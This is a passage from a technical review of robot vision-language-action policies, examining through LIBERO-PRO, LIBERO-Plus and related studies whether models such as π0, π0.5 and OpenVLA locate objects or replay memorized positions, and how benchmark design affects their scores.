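Many policies receive proprioception, which is readings of the arm's joint angles or the hand's position, along with the images. These readings are a few exact numbers, and in a narrow set of demonstrations they predict the next command well. If every demonstration starts from about the same pose and heads for the same patch of table, the arm passes through nearly the same poses each time. A network can then learn which movement follows which pose and make little use of the image. From a new starting pose, the readings match no point on the recorded path, so the learned rule doesn't give a reliable command. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) raises the possibility that, for a two-armed robot, the starting pose even selects which of several motions the policy carries out.

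In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025), Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested the effect of the readings directly. They fine-tuned π0 to put a pen into a holder on a real table 80 cm high, then changed the table's height. The figures are numbers of successes in 30 trials.

| Version of π0 | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With readings | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Readings shifted to match the new height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
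| Random noise of up to 5 cm on the height reading | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| No readings | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| No readings, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row is the most informative because correcting one number, the height reading, restored every success. The images therefore contained what the policy needed, and the incorrect height reading caused the failures.

Moving objects sideways gave a similar result. When Zhao and colleagues shifted the pen holder by 5 or 10 cm, π0 with readings always failed, while the version without readings and with two wide-angle wrist cameras succeeded in 58% of trials. Removing the readings and using those cameras also raised the success rates of two older methods, ACT from 8% to 52% and Diffusion Policy from 0% to 53%. In a shirt-folding task with the arms' mounts moved by 15 cm, the same changes to the inputs raised success from 18% to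 83%.

Removing the overhead camera as well brought success on the pen task to 100%. With the holder 20 cm from its old position, the policy succeeded 80% of the time without the overhead camera and never with it. Wrist cameras move with the hand, so they can show the holder the same way wherever it stands, while the overhead view changes whenever the holder is moved.

Removing the readings works only if the policy commands relative movements of the hand. When the policy commanded joint angles instead, it never succeeded at new heights and positions, because the same change in the joints moves the hand differently depending on the arm's pose.

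None of these tests changed the arm's starting pose. LIBERO-Plus did, and it offers evidence that the readings are not the whole cause of the damage from a new pose. OpenVLA takes no readings, yet it almost never succeeded from a new starting pose. Nora and UniVLA, which also take no readings according to Fei and colleagues, lost 47 and 45 points, while π0, which takes them, lost 88.

A policy without readings can still see the arm. When Suh and colleagues erased the arm's links and the palm of the gripper from the scene view, π0.5 succeeded 18.7% of the time without readings and 63.3% with them. The picture of the arm evidently provides some of the same information as the readings, so a network could tie its movements to a memorized pose through either.

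### The cost of leaving the readings out

On ordinary LIBERO, removing the readings can make almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues' π0 scored 94.5% without them and 93.8% with them. But a much smaller policy in *Let It Be Simple* (2026) scored only 2.0 to 44.0% on the four suites without readings. It followed recorded demonstrations as accurately as the version with readings, and failed only when it had to act on the results of its own movements. Starting from snapshots of its failed trials just before the grasp, the version with readings succeeded in 94.4% of cases and the version without them in 5.6%. π0 may cope so much better because of its size and pretraining.

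Proprioceptive readings can help more on longer tasks. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of giving π0.5 these readings in simulated kitchens. On 45 short tasks, success was 54.6% without readings and 55.7 to 57.7% with them. On 20 tasks with two or three steps, success was 28.4% without readings and 25.8 to 34.4% with the current reading, depending on where it entered the network. The best version received the last eight readings and reached 39.0% on these longer tasks.

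The readings also serve as a backup when a camera fails. In a test by Suh and colleagues with the scene camera black, a real WidowX arm put a block into a bowl in nine of ten trials with the readings and in none without them.

A compromise is to hide the readings in only some of the training samples. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark, *SLA* (2026) reports average success of 38.1% when the policy always had the readings in training, 56.7% when it never had them, and 79.2% when they were hidden in a quarter of the samples. Hiding them in half the samples gave 53.9%, and hiding them in three quarters gave 61.9%. This uneven pattern makes it doubtful whether a quarter is the best share in general.

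## What does the arm do when the object has been moved?

A success rate counts failures without recording where the hand went. Zhou and colleagues looked at the arm's path as well as its score in LIBERO-PRO, the set of harder LIBERO variants that they released in October 2025 and revised in May 2026. The benchmark makes five kinds of change to the forty usual tasks:

- Object: the target gets a new colour, texture or size.
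- Position: objects start in different places.
- Instruction: the sentence has new wording but the same meaning.
- Task: the instruction and the success condition both change, so "pick up the bottle" may become "pick up the bowl". Every object and action involved also occurs in the training data.
- Environment: the scene moves to different surroundings, such as another table.

### Reaching for the training place

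In one example, Zhou and colleagues tested a policy on putting salad dressing in a basket. They exchanged the bottle for a similar one that was not in the training data, and the policy picked it up. They then put alphabet soup where the dressing had been, and the policy made the same movement and tried to pick up the soup. Another figure shows that the arm's path stays almost the same as in an original scene when the target is replaced with an unrelated item, moved, or removed. The hand goes to where the object was in the demonstrations and closes on the wrong item or on air.

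The paper supports these qualitative observations with pictures of selected trials, but it doesn't measure how similar the paths are or count how often the arm behaves this way. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports that in 200 trials with a moved object, the arm reached for the object 29 times. It also reports that both π0 and π0.5 mostly returned to the training positions.

Replacing the target is the weakest of these tests. Once the salad dressing is gone, no movement can satisfy the instruction, and the policy has never seen a demonstration in which the person declined to act. Even a policy that recognized the soup as soup might reasonably guess that it should pick it up. Removing the target has a similar drawback, because the policy must still output some movement and none is correct. When the target has only moved, a correct movement exists and the policy fails to make it, so this test gives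 much stronger evidence of memorization.

Changing only the target's appearance does little harm to the three models that Zhou and colleagues tested themselves. Across the four suites, success was 81 to 98% for OpenVLA, 79 to 95% for π0 and 92 to 98% for π0.5. They call this robustness illusory because the target is still where it was in training, so a policy can reach it without identifying it. That explanation fits MolmoAct, another VLA, less well. Its success fell from 88% to 68% on LIBERO-Goal and from 77% to 54% on LIBERO-Long. A policy that only replayed memorized motions wouldn't react to a new colour, so MolmoAct probably uses the object's appearance, although a new size could also make an object harder to grip.

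### OpenVLA's two grasping spots

In *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) moved the target around the table and watched where one policy sent the arm. They used the published version of OpenVLA that its developers had fine-tuned on LIBERO-Object. Each scene in that suite contains the target, five other objects and a basket, and each of the six objects has its own starting square. The squares are 5 cm wide if the paper's coordinates are in metres. Pang and colleagues state that the target occupied only two of these squares in training, numbered 0 and 1.

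The study has three parts, with ten trials for each task and position:

- All six objects are present, and the target exchanges places with each of the others in turn.
- The target is alone on the table and starts in each of the six squares.
- The target is alone and starts in each of four new squares.

OpenVLA succeeded in at most half of the trials when the target was in square 0 or 1, and in none when it was in any of the other four squares or the four new ones. Removing the other objects made almost no difference, so they didn't cause the failures.

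At the start of each trial, the hand went straight to square 0 or square 1, apparently at random, without searching or changing course. If the target was there, the arm picked it up and completed the task. Otherwise the gripper closed without it. Ten trials per position is a small number, but across the suite's ten tasks the arm failed all 1,200 trials in which the target was outside those two squares.

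The evidence that OpenVLA chooses between two places is stronger than the evidence that it chooses at random. A fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads six or more times in 38% of cases. If the policy chose by a fair toss and then always grasped correctly, it should have scored above 50% in seven or eight of the twenty combinations of task and training square, in each of the first two parts of the study. It never scored above 50% in either part, so either the grasp often failed even at the right square, or the choice wasn't a fair toss.

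The 50% ceiling is also hard to reconcile with OpenVLA's ordinary results. OpenVLA averages 76.5% over the four suites, so a 50% score on one would require an average of 85% on the other three, including the long tasks. Something probably guides OpenVLA to the correct square more often than chance in the standard test.

Pang and colleagues may have removed that guidance by how they started each trial. They reset the simulator without loading the benchmark's stored starting states, because those files slightly shift the objects, the basket and the hand. Their scenes therefore looked a little different from the standard ones even when the target was in its usual square. This could have made the arm's normally reliable choice of square unreliable, but it can't easily explain why the arm only went to the two training squares. Whether the scene or the instruction normally selects the square is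 a separate question.

### When two objects exchange places

LIBERO-PRO includes a similar test for all forty tasks, in which the target or another task-relevant object swaps places with something else in the scene. The position scores on Zhou and colleagues' leaderboard come from this test. The table gives success rates in percent. NORA is the model that the LIBERO-Plus study calls Nora, and X-VLA is a smaller VLA with 0.9 billion parameters.

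| Model | Goal | Spatial | Long | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 38 | 20 | 8 | 17 |
| MolmoAct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| NORA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The row labelled OpenVLA probably shows results for OpenVLA-OFT. The model in that row scored 93 to 99% on the four unperturbed suites in the same evaluation, close to OpenVLA-OFT's usual result and far above the original OpenVLA's. Zhou and colleagues' sample code for OpenVLA also runs inside the OpenVLA-OFT software. If the row does show OpenVLA-OFT, then two different policies built on the same pretrained model failed whenever the target was moved from its training position, one in the study by Pang and colleagues and the other in the swap test.

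*LIBERO PRO Webpage*, the project page by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), gives scores for individual tasks. π0 succeeded in 10% of trials on two LIBERO-Object tasks, which would make its average for that suite 2% rather than zero.

The single-task scores also show that π0.5's 38% on LIBERO-Goal is an average over swaps it almost always handled and swaps it never handled. The policy succeeded in 88 to 98% of trials on four of the ten tasks and in none on the other six. On LIBERO-Spatial, two tasks with 98% and 90% account for nearly the whole average of 20%.

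In four of the Goal tasks, the robot has to move the bowl. After the swap, π0.5 put the bowl in the drawer in 94% of trials but never put it on the plate, the stove or the cabinet. In the unperturbed scenes, it succeeded at each of the four tasks at least 90% of the time. Perhaps the benchmark moves different things in the four tasks, so that one swap is much easier than the others. Or π0.5 may have learned to locate the bowl in one task and to go to a fixed place in the rest. We can't tell which explanation is right from the success rates alone.

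LIBERO-Spatial's instructions identify the bowl by its location, so if "the bowl next to the plate" is moved away from the plate, the instruction no longer describes it. Zhou and colleagues write that their new positions respect the task definitions, which should exclude such cases, but a low score on this suite still deserves more caution than one on LIBERO-Object, where each target has its own name.

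LIBERO-Plus found a much milder effect on the same suite, where layout changes hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT. But some of those changes only added objects, whereas a swap always moves an object that matters to the task and puts another in its place.

### How far can the target move?

The swap test has no adjustable distance, but LIBERO-PRO also has a graded displacement test, for LIBERO-Object alone, that moves the target along one axis of the table in five steps labelled 0.1 to 0.5. Zhou and colleagues report that success rates fall to zero beyond 0.2 units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond 0.4 for π0.5. They do not define the unit.

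Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, found from the released scene files that each step of 0.1 is 7 cm, so OpenVLA and π0 fail beyond 14 cm, and π0.5 beyond 28 cm. A distance of 14 cm is almost three times the width of the square in which the target normally starts, although Zhou and colleagues attribute such failures to putting a cup "in a slightly different position".

Singh and Kanjilal then ran the official LIBERO version of π0.5 for 200 trials at each level. The last two columns of the table count trials that no policy could have completed.

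| Distance moved | Success along x (%) | Success along y (%) | Impossible trials, x | Impossible trials, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91.0 | 92.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 cm | 59.5 | 61.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 cm | 39.5 | 18.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 cm | 10.5 | 7.0 | 0 | 20 |
| 35 cm | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

*RageVLA*, a preprint, tests π0.5 as a rival to its own policy, but the setup seems fair to π0.5. It completed all 200 trials in the unperturbed scenes and 19.5% of the LIBERO-Object swap trials, compared with 17% on the leaderboard. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* starts from a similar figure, 16.6%, on the same test.

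The impossible trials are a defect of the released files. At 35 cm along x, the target starts beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. Along y, the files remove any object that overlaps the target's new position, including the basket in one task at 28 cm and in four at 35 cm. A fifth scene at 35 cm doesn't load. A perfect policy would therefore score only 50% at 35 cm, the last level.

This defect doesn't explain π0.5's results, because π0.5 also failed all 200 of the 35 cm trials that were possible. The shorter distances weren't too hard in themselves either, since Singh and Kanjilal's own policy, trained on rearranged scenes, succeeded in 86.5% of trials at 28 cm along x.

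### What a gradual decline implies

Blind playback should fail abruptly once the object has been moved too far. In the earlier example with the block, it worked up to a displacement of 1.5 cm and failed beyond that. If a gripper opens to 8 cm, an object that fits into it can be at most 4 cm from the middle when the fingers close around it. A long package might allow a larger error along its length, but probably not in nine out of ten trials and along both axes of the table. π0.5's success at 7 cm therefore shows that it uses its images to adjust the reach.

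The adjustment could be real but incomplete. Suppose that when the target moves by a distance d, the policy shifts its reach by only a fraction k of that distance. The hand then misses by (1 − k)d. If the gripper tolerates an error c, the grasp works as long as

(1 − k)d ≤ c

so the largest displacement the policy can handle is

d_max = c / (1 − k)

With c = 1.5 cm as in the example, a policy that makes 80% of the correction can handle an object moved 7.5 cm, one that makes 90% can handle 15 cm, and one that makes 95% can handle 30 cm. Each limit is sharp, but k and c probably vary between objects and between trials, so average performance would decline gradually, much as π0.5's does.

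Two other mechanisms could produce the same curve. The hand might go all the way to the target in some trials and all the way to the training place in others, missing the target more often at larger distances. Or π0.5 might find some of the ten objects at nearly any distance and others hardly at all, as its uneven results on the swap test suggest. The average success rate is compatible with both of these and with an incomplete correction. Recording where the hand comes down would help identify an incomplete correction, which leaves the hand between the two places, while the other mechanisms leave it at one or the other.

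The direction of the move also matters. π0.5 succeeded about twice as often when the object was moved 21 cm along x as when it was moved 21 cm along y, and with 200 trials on each axis the difference is too large to be chance.

The drop that Zhou and colleagues describe for OpenVLA and π0 looks more like the abrupt kind. But if these policies still worked at 14 cm, they must have corrected their reach to some extent, because the gripper's tolerance can't account for that distance. Steps of 7 cm also make it hard to tell a sudden drop from a steep slope. The original OpenVLA did worse in the study by Pang and colleagues. It never succeeded in one new square whose centre is, by their coordinates, only about 7 cm from the centre of training square 1. This is further reason to think the leaderboard's OpenVLA is a different model, since OpenVLA-OFT usually has a wrist camera that could guide small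 corrections.

### Two tests under one name

The swap test and graded displacement are easy to confuse because LIBERO-PRO treats both as changes of position. Singh and Kanjilal separate them in an appendix. The leaderboard's position scores all come from the swap test, which covers the four suites and has no levels. Graded displacement covers only LIBERO-Object, and no leaderboard entry includes it.

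On LIBERO-Object alone, π0.5 succeeds in about 60% of trials when the target moves 14 cm and in 19.5% when the target swaps places with another object, so a paper could make the same model look moderately robust or badly brittle depending on which test it reported. π0.5's 38% on the swap test comes from LIBERO-Goal, while the graded curve comes from LIBERO-Object, so those two results differ in suite as well as in test.

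Distance may explain most of the gap between the two results. According to the coordinates Pang and colleagues give, swapping the target with another object in LIBERO-Object would move it between 11 and 38 cm. Averaged over the two axes, π0.5's success rate is 29% when the target is moved 21 cm and 9% when it is moved 28 cm, and its swap score lies between these values. So having another object in the target's training position might lower success little beyond the effect of distance. It does change how the policy fails, because a hand that returns to that position after a swap can pick up the other object.

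### How the benchmark's total hides the failures

The leaderboard also gives each model a total, averaged over all combinations of the five changes and four suites. Singh and Kanjilal criticize this total because two of the changes, to the object's appearance and to the wording of the instruction, leave the layout and task the same. A policy that replays its training motions can score highly on these. The table gives their separate averages, in percent, for these two changes and for the ones that move objects or alter the task.

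| Model | Total | New appearance or wording | New position or task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 52 | 95 | 0 |
| π0 | 44 | 90 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 53 | 96 | 11 |
| MolmoAct | 41 | 81 | 1 |
| NORA | 40 | 78 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 46 | 88 | 4 |

OpenVLA and π0.5 have total scores one point apart, but π0.5 is the only one of the six policies that succeeded more than a few times after objects were moved. OpenVLA scored 52% overall but never succeeded in the trials with a new position or a new task.

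A policy that selected the right demonstration for every task and replayed it perfectly would succeed under new appearances and new wording. It would also succeed in new environments if the objects stayed in the same places, but it would fail whenever the positions or the task changed. It would therefore succeed in twelve of the twenty combinations and score 60%, higher than any model in the table. The leaderboard averages only sixteen combinations for MolmoAct, NORA and X-VLA, because they have no environment scores. On those sixteen, the same policy would score 50%, which is also higher than any of the three.

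Zhou and colleagues warn that replacing the environment sometimes makes the objects on the table move at random, for reasons they had not found, so some failures in the environment scores may be further cases of moved objects. These scores strongly affect the ranking. Averaged over the suites, OpenVLA scores 68% and π0 scores 39% when the environment is replaced, and this difference accounts for about three quarters of the eight-point gap between their totals.

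It is also unclear which instruction the policies received. According to Singh and Kanjilal, the benchmark's software takes the instruction from the task file's name, which stays the same when the text inside the file changes. An ordinary evaluation program would then give the policy the original instruction. In that case, the wording test repeats the unperturbed test, and the task test measures whether the robot reaches a new goal without being told what it is.

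Singh and Kanjilal could not establish how each leaderboard entry handled this. They cite a re-evaluation of π0.5 from a discussion thread about the benchmark's code. With the sentence from the file name, π0.5's total was 54%, close to the leaderboard's 53%. With the correct sentence, its success on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26%, while its success under new wording stayed at 96%. Nobody has peer-reviewed these figures, and Singh and Kanjilal did not repeat the runs, but the figures make the leaderboard's zeros for changed tasks doubtful. This problem does not affect the zeros for changed positions, because a swap doesn't change the instruction. In the same thread, π0.5 averaged 27% on the swap test, compared with 21% on the leaderboard.

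## Does the instruction still steer the arm?

When Pang and colleagues moved objects around in LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA's hand kept going to one of two fixed squares. Either the images or the instruction could have determined which square. Each scene in that suite belongs to one task, so during training the objects on the table were enough to identify the task. A network that predicts the recorded movements from the images alone has in effect memorized one task per scene.

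A policy can't tell from the scene which task to do in LIBERO-Goal, because all ten tasks share one layout. Without an instruction, it could at best pick one of them and would succeed in about a tenth of the trials.

### Blank and meaningless instructions

Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT with an empty instruction on all four suites. They report that success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed and that only LIBERO-Long showed a significant loss, which they attribute to long tasks needing more guidance. They give the scores only in a chart. The claim is hard to believe for LIBERO-Goal, unless the network can detect differences between the starting states of the ten tasks. It is plausible for LIBERO-Object, and may explain why rewording the instructions did this model so little harm.

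The abstract goes further and says models tend to ignore instructions "completely". That is too strong even for OpenVLA-OFT, which lost 16 points when the instructions were reworded, because rewording would not affect a policy that ignored them completely.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with nonsense strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx", and the arm followed nearly the same path to the bottle. This is a single illustrated example, again from a scene where the task can be inferred without the instruction, and the paper doesn't name the model or report the number of trials.

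π0 behaves very differently. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, removed its instruction in two ways, either filling the text with spaces or masking it entirely. (This is Quanyi Li, not the Li of the camera experiments.) Each score without an instruction comes from 100 trials, and the table gives success in percent.

| Instruction | Object | Goal | Spatial |
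|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 95 | 97 |
| Spaces only | 28 | 16 | 23 |
| Masked | 11 | 14 | 24 |

The Goal scores are close to the 10% that a policy without instructions should achieve. The Object scores are lower than one might expect. According to Li, the target is in the centre of the scene in five of the ten tasks and in the top-right corner in the other five, so a policy that always went to the centre would score about 50%. π0 scored less than this, so removing the instruction did more than remove the information about which of the two places to go to. A missing instruction is also an unfamiliar input, like a black camera frame. Neither version of the missing instruction contains any information about the task, so the gap between 28% and 11% must come from how the network reacts to the two kinds of empty input.

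Li also gave the policies wrong instructions. Li told them to pick up the cream cheese in every LIBERO-Object task with a central target, and the alphabet soup in every task with a target in the corner. The instruction therefore named the wrong object in eight of the ten tasks, although the named object was in the scene. OpenVLA-OFT still picked up the original target and succeeded in 99% of trials, π0 in 94%, UniVLA in 90% and π0-FAST in 86%.

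OpenVLA-OFT's result is what we would expect if it ignored the instruction. That can't explain π0's result, because π0 succeeded in at most 28% of trials without an instruction. π0 needs an instruction, but the instruction can name the wrong object, as long as the target is now where that object was during training.

### Two shortcuts with different predictions

These results are consistent with two different shortcuts. A policy with a scene shortcut does the task that was paired with the scene in training, regardless of the instruction. A policy with an instruction shortcut uses the instruction to select the place where the named object was in training, and moves there whether or not the object is still there. Li calls the second shortcut spatial overfitting. The table shows where each policy should send the hand in two tests, compared with a policy that locates the object in the image.

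| Policy | Target moved, same instruction | Same scene, different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| Scene shortcut | Target's training place | Place of the scene's original target |
| Instruction shortcut | Target's training place | Requested object's training place |
| Visual grounding | Target's new position | Requested object's current position |

Requesting a different object can distinguish the two shortcuts, but only if someone records where the arm goes. Moving the target can't, because both shortcuts send the arm to the same place. Fei and colleagues changed the requested object in both the instruction and the success condition, for instance from "alphabet soup" to "tomato sauce". Success fell to nearly zero, and the drop was especially severe for OpenVLA-OFT. Either shortcut would produce that score whenever the newly requested object isn't in its own training place. Stronger evidence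 for a scene shortcut is that the arm tended to carry out the original task in the trials they inspected.

### Where six policies first close the gripper

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports both tests for six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object scenes. It records when the gripper command first changes from open to closed and which object is nearest to the hand at that moment. Two of the six models, SmolVLA and TurboVLA, have not come up before. SmolVLA is small and inexpensive, and TurboVLA is designed to run in real time on a consumer graphics card.

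The second test used scenes in which the requested object, its location in training, and the scene's original target were in three different places. Each instruction was a sentence from the training data, so the wording was familiar to every policy. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the hand first closed at each place when the instruction requested an object other than the original target. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA had 100 trials each, and the other policies had 200 each.

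| Model | Original target's place | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 83.5 | 15 | 0 | 1.5 |
| π0-FAST | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 | 3 |
| π0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| π0.5 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The earlier results therefore don't conflict. OpenVLA-OFT keeps its LIBERO-Object score without an instruction because the scene determines where it moves, while π0 loses most of its score because its destination depends on the words. Neither policy moves the hand to the object that the instruction names, so π0's dependence on its instruction isn't evidence that it looks for the object.

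When the target and another object swapped places but the instruction stayed the same, the five models other than π0.5 first closed the gripper at the target's old position in 796 of 800 trials and never on the target. π0.5 closed it on the target in 42 of 200 trials. In 14 of those 42, the swap had moved the target to the suite's other training position, where a shortcut could also have led the gripper, so only the other 28 are clear cases.

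π0.5 reached the right object in only 2 of 200 trials after a new request but did so far more often after a swap, and it is unclear why. It may be more likely to move to a memorized destination when the scene looks exactly as it did in training. The 36 trials in which π0.5 returned to the original target's place would fit that explanation, since they show the scene influencing the policy even though the instruction usually directs it.

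The models in this comparison also differ in their training tasks as well as their design. The versions of OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA tested here had been fine-tuned only on LIBERO-Object, where the words are never needed. π0 and π0.5 each use a single version for all the suites, including LIBERO-Goal, where the words are essential. The π models may therefore respond to the sentence because of their training tasks rather than their design. SmolVLA is a possible counterexample, because it mostly followed the scene even though its version appears from its name to cover all of LIBERO.

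These results come from five scenes in one suite with only two training places. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports results for π0.5 on LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives ordinary LIBERO scenes other feasible instructions. The policy reached the requested object first in 7.4% of trials on the Object suite and 30.3% on the Spatial suite. The size of the problem depends on the suite, but even 30.3% is low.

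### Which instruction did the policy receive?

LIBERO-PRO's near-zero scores on changed tasks would be further evidence of these shortcuts only if the policies received the new instructions, and Singh and Kanjilal could not confirm that they did.

The LIBERO-PRO paper is itself ambiguous on this point. Zhou and colleagues describe a changed task as one with a new target or action, and classify it as a change to the instruction. But their formula for it is

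T⁽ᵀ⁾ = (l, e, G⁽ᵀ⁾)

where only the success test G has changed and the instruction l is the old one. This may be just a slip in notation. The benchmark's maintainers recommend reading the sentence from the simulated environment, which contains the new wording, and not from the task file's name.

In the informal re-run from the discussion thread, which followed that recommendation, π0.5's score on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26%. Singh and Kanjilal report that it scored 53% on the Spatial suite, 22% on Goal, 18% on Long and 10% on Object, with 100 trials per task.

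*Seeing Is Not Reaching* provides a better-documented check. When given the new request, π0.5 succeeded in 29.6% of trials on the Object, Goal and Spatial suites, close to the re-run's average of 28.3% on the same suites. π0, which scored zero throughout the leaderboard's changed-task column, succeeded in 24.7%. OpenVLA-OFT, which is probably the model the leaderboard lists as OpenVLA, succeeded in 9.7%. The leaderboard's near-zero scores therefore understate how often these policies can complete a changed task, and the old instruction is the most likely reason.

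The corrected scores still don't show that the policies can locate the object named in the instruction. In LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks share one layout, a policy with an instruction shortcut still reaches the right object when the request changes. In LIBERO-Object, where the requested object can be far from where it was in training, success in the re-run was only 10%. The gripper data are consistent with this. Across the three suites, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 reached the requested object first in 33 to 45% of trials, and the three models that follow the scene did so in 15 to 22%.

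### The same request in different words

A policy can also respond to its instruction but misread it. Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Goal, Different Words*, using world-action models, which predict future camera images along with the robot's movements. They tested NVIDIA's Cosmos3 Nano and Cosmos3 Edge, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Action, on four scenes from the simulated benchmark RoboLab. Each scene serves several goals, so the scene alone can't determine the task. In one, the robot may have to put a cube to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind a bowl.

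The test had twelve goals, each worded three ways. One goal was to put a mustard bottle to the right of a raisin box. The first wording was a plain command. The second asked the robot to move the bottle "so that the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box", and the third asked it to move the bottle "so that the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle". Each of the three models attempted every wording from the same eight starting states, for a total of 864 trials.

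A placement counted as a success if the requested relation held for one second while the object was supported, nearly still and out of contact with the gripper. On average, the second wording succeeded 12.2 percentage points more often than the third, with a 95% interval of 8.6 to 15.4. The gap was extreme for the mustard goal, with 20 successes in 24 trials for the second wording and two for the third. But the third wording worked better for the cube that belonged behind the bowl, and in that scene the differences cancelled out. The two wordings differ in both the order of the objects and the word for the relation, so the experiment can't separate those effects.

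These scores only loosely measure how well the policies follow instructions. Three of the twelve goals were already true before the robot moved. In one trial, Cosmos3 Nano got the cube behind the bowl by moving the bowl. The policies also disturbed many of their own placements. The requested arrangement appeared at some point in 43.2% of trials but was still there at the end in only 21.8%.

Abbas and colleagues tested language separately from movement by asking each policy's language model, for ten of the goals, which object should move and where. From text alone, FLUX's model interpreted all ten sentences of the second kind correctly but only four of the third. All six errors reversed the relation. For example, it took the mustard sentence to mean that the bottle belonged on the left. Cosmos3 Edge interpreted eight sentences of the second kind and four of the third correctly. Cosmos3 Nano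 got all of them right from text, and misread two of the third kind only when it also received images. Nano's robot trials still showed the same overall advantage for the second wording. Misread sentences may contribute to the failed placements, but Abbas and colleagues do not claim to have shown that they cause them.

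## What has the policy stored: whole motions, or places tied to names?

When someone moves the target and the robot's hand still closes where the target was during training, the policy must have stored something from the demonstrations. It may have stored complete motions, short stretches of motion, or just places to head for. All three can lead to the same empty grasp, but they would lead to different behavior in other situations.

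- Replay without feedback: the policy works out which task it faces and reproduces one recorded motion from beginning to end, like Policy A in the earlier example.
- Lookup: each time the policy receives new images, it finds the most similar moment in the demonstrations and outputs the commands that followed it.
- Place retrieval: the instruction, or a name in it, selects a place on the table, as in the instruction shortcut. The policy sends the hand there and uses the images to correct the approach.

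| | Object a few centimetres from its training place | Someone pushes the arm off its path | First half of one task, second half of another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay without feedback | Same path as in training | The error stays until the end | Fails, because no recording contains this motion |
| Lookup | Path of the closest recording | Continues from the most similar recorded moment | Works only if the second task's recordings contain a similar moment |
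| Place retrieval | Path bends towards the object | Heads for the same place from the new position | Works if the policy knows both places |

Replay without feedback does not explain the behavior of VLAs well. The models that Fei and colleagues tested nearly always failed when every camera image was black, and π0.5 often picks up an object 14 cm from its usual place, which is too far for the gripper's tolerance to explain the success. Lookup is harder to rule out because it uses the images at every step.

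### A lookup table in place of a policy

The best evidence for lookup comes from a simpler kind of policy. Diffusion Policy generates a chunk of movements by starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps, much as π0 does with flow matching, but it has no language model and receives no instruction. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one to grasp a cup with a real arm. They recorded 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place, evenly spaced around an empty square. They hypothesize that such a policy memorizes a table of action sequences, matches the current images to the closest training images, and outputs the sequence that goes with them.

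To measure copying, they compared each path the policy produced with all the recorded ones, using the score

S = 1 − d(r, 1) / d(1, 2)

Here d(r, 1) is the average distance between the policy's path and the closest recording, and d(1, 2) is the distance between that recording and the second closest. An exact copy scores 1, and a path halfway between the two recordings scores 0.5. The score does not measure success, so a robot that misses the cup can still score 1.

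With the cup at its training places, the scores were close to 1. When He and colleagues put the cup between training places, the policy closely followed the recording for one of the neighbouring places instead of producing a path in between. This is the most informative of their tests, because elsewhere a high score doesn't rule out small visual corrections. If two recordings are 10 cm apart, a path that departs from one of them by 1 cm still scores 0.9.

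They also replaced the fixed camera's picture with a photograph of a cat or a dog while the cup stood at a training place. The policy still output a movement that closely matched a recorded one, and unfamiliar pictures tended to trigger the same one or two recordings. A policy that computed each movement afresh from the image would probably have moved erratically. The wrist camera still showed the real scene, though, so the policy kept some valid information. Its movement matched the correct recording in five of the seven altered conditions, which also included extra objects and new shadows.

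He and colleagues then built an explicit table, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). Its encoder turns camera images into a short code. The encoder is trained to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same frame and dissimilar codes to different frames. ALT stores a code for every frame of the demonstrations, along with a record of which demonstration and moment the frame came from. On the robot, it encodes the current observation, finds the most similar stored code and plays the movements that followed that frame. If the similarity of the best match falls below a threshold, ALT reports an unfamiliar scene and switches to a safe fallback.

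With the cup at its training places, ALT and the Diffusion Policy both succeeded in every trial, while a lookup that compared raw pixels succeeded in 63.3%. ALT took 0.009 seconds per prediction and used 45.5 megabytes of memory, compared with 2.65 seconds and 5.3 gigabytes for the Diffusion Policy. The equal success rates show that a lookup is enough for this task, but they don't prove that the two methods work the same way. The evidence that the Diffusion Policy behaves like a lookup comes from the robot's paths.

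Pure lookup needs many demonstrations to cover a table. If the training places form a square grid with spacing s, a cup can be as far as s/√2, or about 0.7s, from the nearest one. If the gripper tolerates an error of 1.5 cm in any direction, the places can be at most 2.1 cm apart, and covering an area of 40 by 60 cm would take more than 500 demonstrations.

Whether a model memorizes probably depends on how densely its data cover the possibilities. In a toy experiment, a large diffusion model trained on 20 points from the outline of a star reproduced those points, but when trained on 100,000 it traced the whole star. In similar experiments with other shapes, models trained on few points still filled the gaps where the points were close together. LIBERO's demonstrations of a task begin from very similar layouts, so a policy might likewise learn to make fine corrections only within the small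 area of the table that those layouts cover.

This is speculation for VLAs. He et al. studied policies that are small by VLA standards and were trained on a few demonstrations of one grasping task. They leave open whether their result holds for larger datasets.

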